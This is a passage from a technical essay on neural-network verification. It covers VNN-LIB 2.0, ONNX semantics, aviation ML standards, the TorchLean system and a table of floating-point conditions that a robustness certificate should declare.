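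The property language has advanced further. Daggitt (2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with software that reads and type-checks queries. Its developers had to define precisely what a query means, although ONNX has no formal semantics to build on. Roy and colleagues solved this with what they call a network theory, a list of the definitions that any model format must supply. These include the number types and their possible values, basic arithmetic operations, and a mathematical function that gives the output of each part of a network. Each version of ONNX's operators would have its own network theory, and the verifier finds the version number in the model file. Roy and colleagues point out that people sometimes report a result without the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, and that readers need both to know what the result means.

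The standard has also been checked for internal consistency in the proof assistant Agda, but that check covers the query language. The bit-by-bit meaning of an ONNX model, which a `float32` query depends on, still has to be defined. The network theory also expects one function per output and has no obvious place for a runtime that may return any of several results for the same input. Whoever defines that meaning would therefore have to choose one order of addition or change the framework.

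Version 2.0 of the language removes another mismatch by allowing more than one network per query. Version 1.0 allowed only one, so people who wanted to compare two networks merged them into one file first, and the proof was then about a file that nobody would deploy.

A group within the ONNX community began work in 2024 on a version of the format for safety-related systems, with a precise semantics for a subset of the operators. Cordeiro and colleagues described the group as "still embryonic" in early 2025, and Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it had not announced a release date. The group must decide whether to prescribe the order in which the terms of a sum are added. Many existing GPU kernels would not comply with a single prescribed order, but allowing any order would require every proof to cover a range of results.

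The same choice arises in aviation. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It treats a model's design and implementation as separate stages and requires developers to show that the implementation preserves the model's meaning. For a neural network, this could mean reproducing every bit of a reference computation or staying within a stated error. Either is enough for a robustness proof, but the second requires subtracting the permitted error from every margin.

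### One definition for running and proving

Using the same definition for a network and its verified copy would remove the gap between them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea in Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. A developer writes a network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations, which it can evaluate with exact real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals. The theorems, the bound propagation and the running program all refer to the same graph, so no export step between them can change the network.

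The float32 version models each number bit by bit, including subnormals and infinities. George and colleagues proved that, as long as nothing overflows, each basic operation returns the exact result rounded to float32. Error bounds like those Murray used assume this property, which is proved here for the program that runs.

TorchLean's float32 model is extremely slow to run. In one experiment, a search for inputs that would violate a safety condition on a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in the float32 model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

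TorchLean can call GPU kernels to reach realistic speeds, but the proof does not cover them. The system attaches to each kernel the condition that its output approximately equals the float32 definition. This condition holds only under declared assumptions about the number type, the memory layout, the rounding mode, the order of addition and whether the kernel is deterministic. If developers have only tested the agreement, TorchLean records it as an assumption. This is more transparent than the usual practice, but "approximately" is too vague for a robustness certificate. Someone still has to prove an error bound and subtract it from the margin.

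TorchLean's results on standard problems are also modest. Bound propagation inside Lean proved the required property for 6 of 30 competition-style problems with handwritten digits. An external program found strong enough bounds for 13, but TorchLean accepts those only after its own checker replays them. The replay used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean can't prove properties of, so even the checked results depend on trusting that arithmetic.

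Cordeiro and colleagues had called for something similar a year earlier: a single language for training a network, stating its properties and describing its floating-point numbers. They compared eight existing tools on five problems, including the implementation gap and how to produce checkable proofs, and none addressed all five.

### What a certificate should declare

Until such systems are fast enough, a certificate can at least list the conditions under which it holds. Suppose a developer certifies a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits on a CPU, one image at a time, using generated C code. A complete declaration might look like this:

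| Item | Declaration | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Network and property | Digital fingerprint of the weights; ONNX and VNN-LIB versions; query typed `float32` | Recompute the fingerprint from the deployed weights |
| Input preparation | Each pixel value from 0 to 255, divided by 255 in float32 | Run all 256 values and compare |
| Number format | float32 for every weight, product and sum | Inspect the machine code for other formats |
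| Rounding | To nearest, ties to even; subnormals not replaced with zero | Read the processor's settings at start-up and run test sums |
| Permitted orders | Left to right, bias last, each product rounded before it is added | Compare the source with the proof, then recover the order from the running program with FPRev |
| Kernels and libraries | Generated code only; no auto-tuning; no math library | List the outside routines that the program calls |
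| Compiler | CompCert, with version and options | Rebuild the program and compare the files |
| Hardware | Named processor models | Refuse to start on any other model; run arithmetic tests |
| Range | No overflow on any permitted input | Prove it from the verifier's bounds |

The table has a row on input preparation because a network's inputs often come from other software. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy when the study covered the whole image pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. A proof about the network's inputs does not account for two devices turning the same scene into different inputs.

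The checks differ in strength. The verifier can prove that nothing overflows, and running all 256 pixel values checks that row exhaustively. CompCert's theorem covers only its main translation stages, so inspecting the machine code guards against mistakes in the rest. No one can prove that a physical processor follows its manual, so the hardware row relies on tests and the manufacturer's verification.

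On a GPU, the developer would probably declare less about the order of additions and more about the kernels. The entry for permitted orders could read "any order of float32 additions", with the any-order error bound in the proof. The proof would then hold for any batch size and scheduling, provided the margins are large enough to cover the bound. The kernel entry would have to exclude Winograd convolution and tensor cores, or name a model of their arithmetic and an error bound derived from it. A developer who prefers the narrower bounds of a single order could instead name a batch-invariant kernel, the GPU model and the library version.

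After a library update, a developer whose certificate covers only one order has to rerun the order test and, if the order has changed, repeat the verification. A certificate that covers every order remains valid, provided that the new kernel still uses the declared format and computes the same products.
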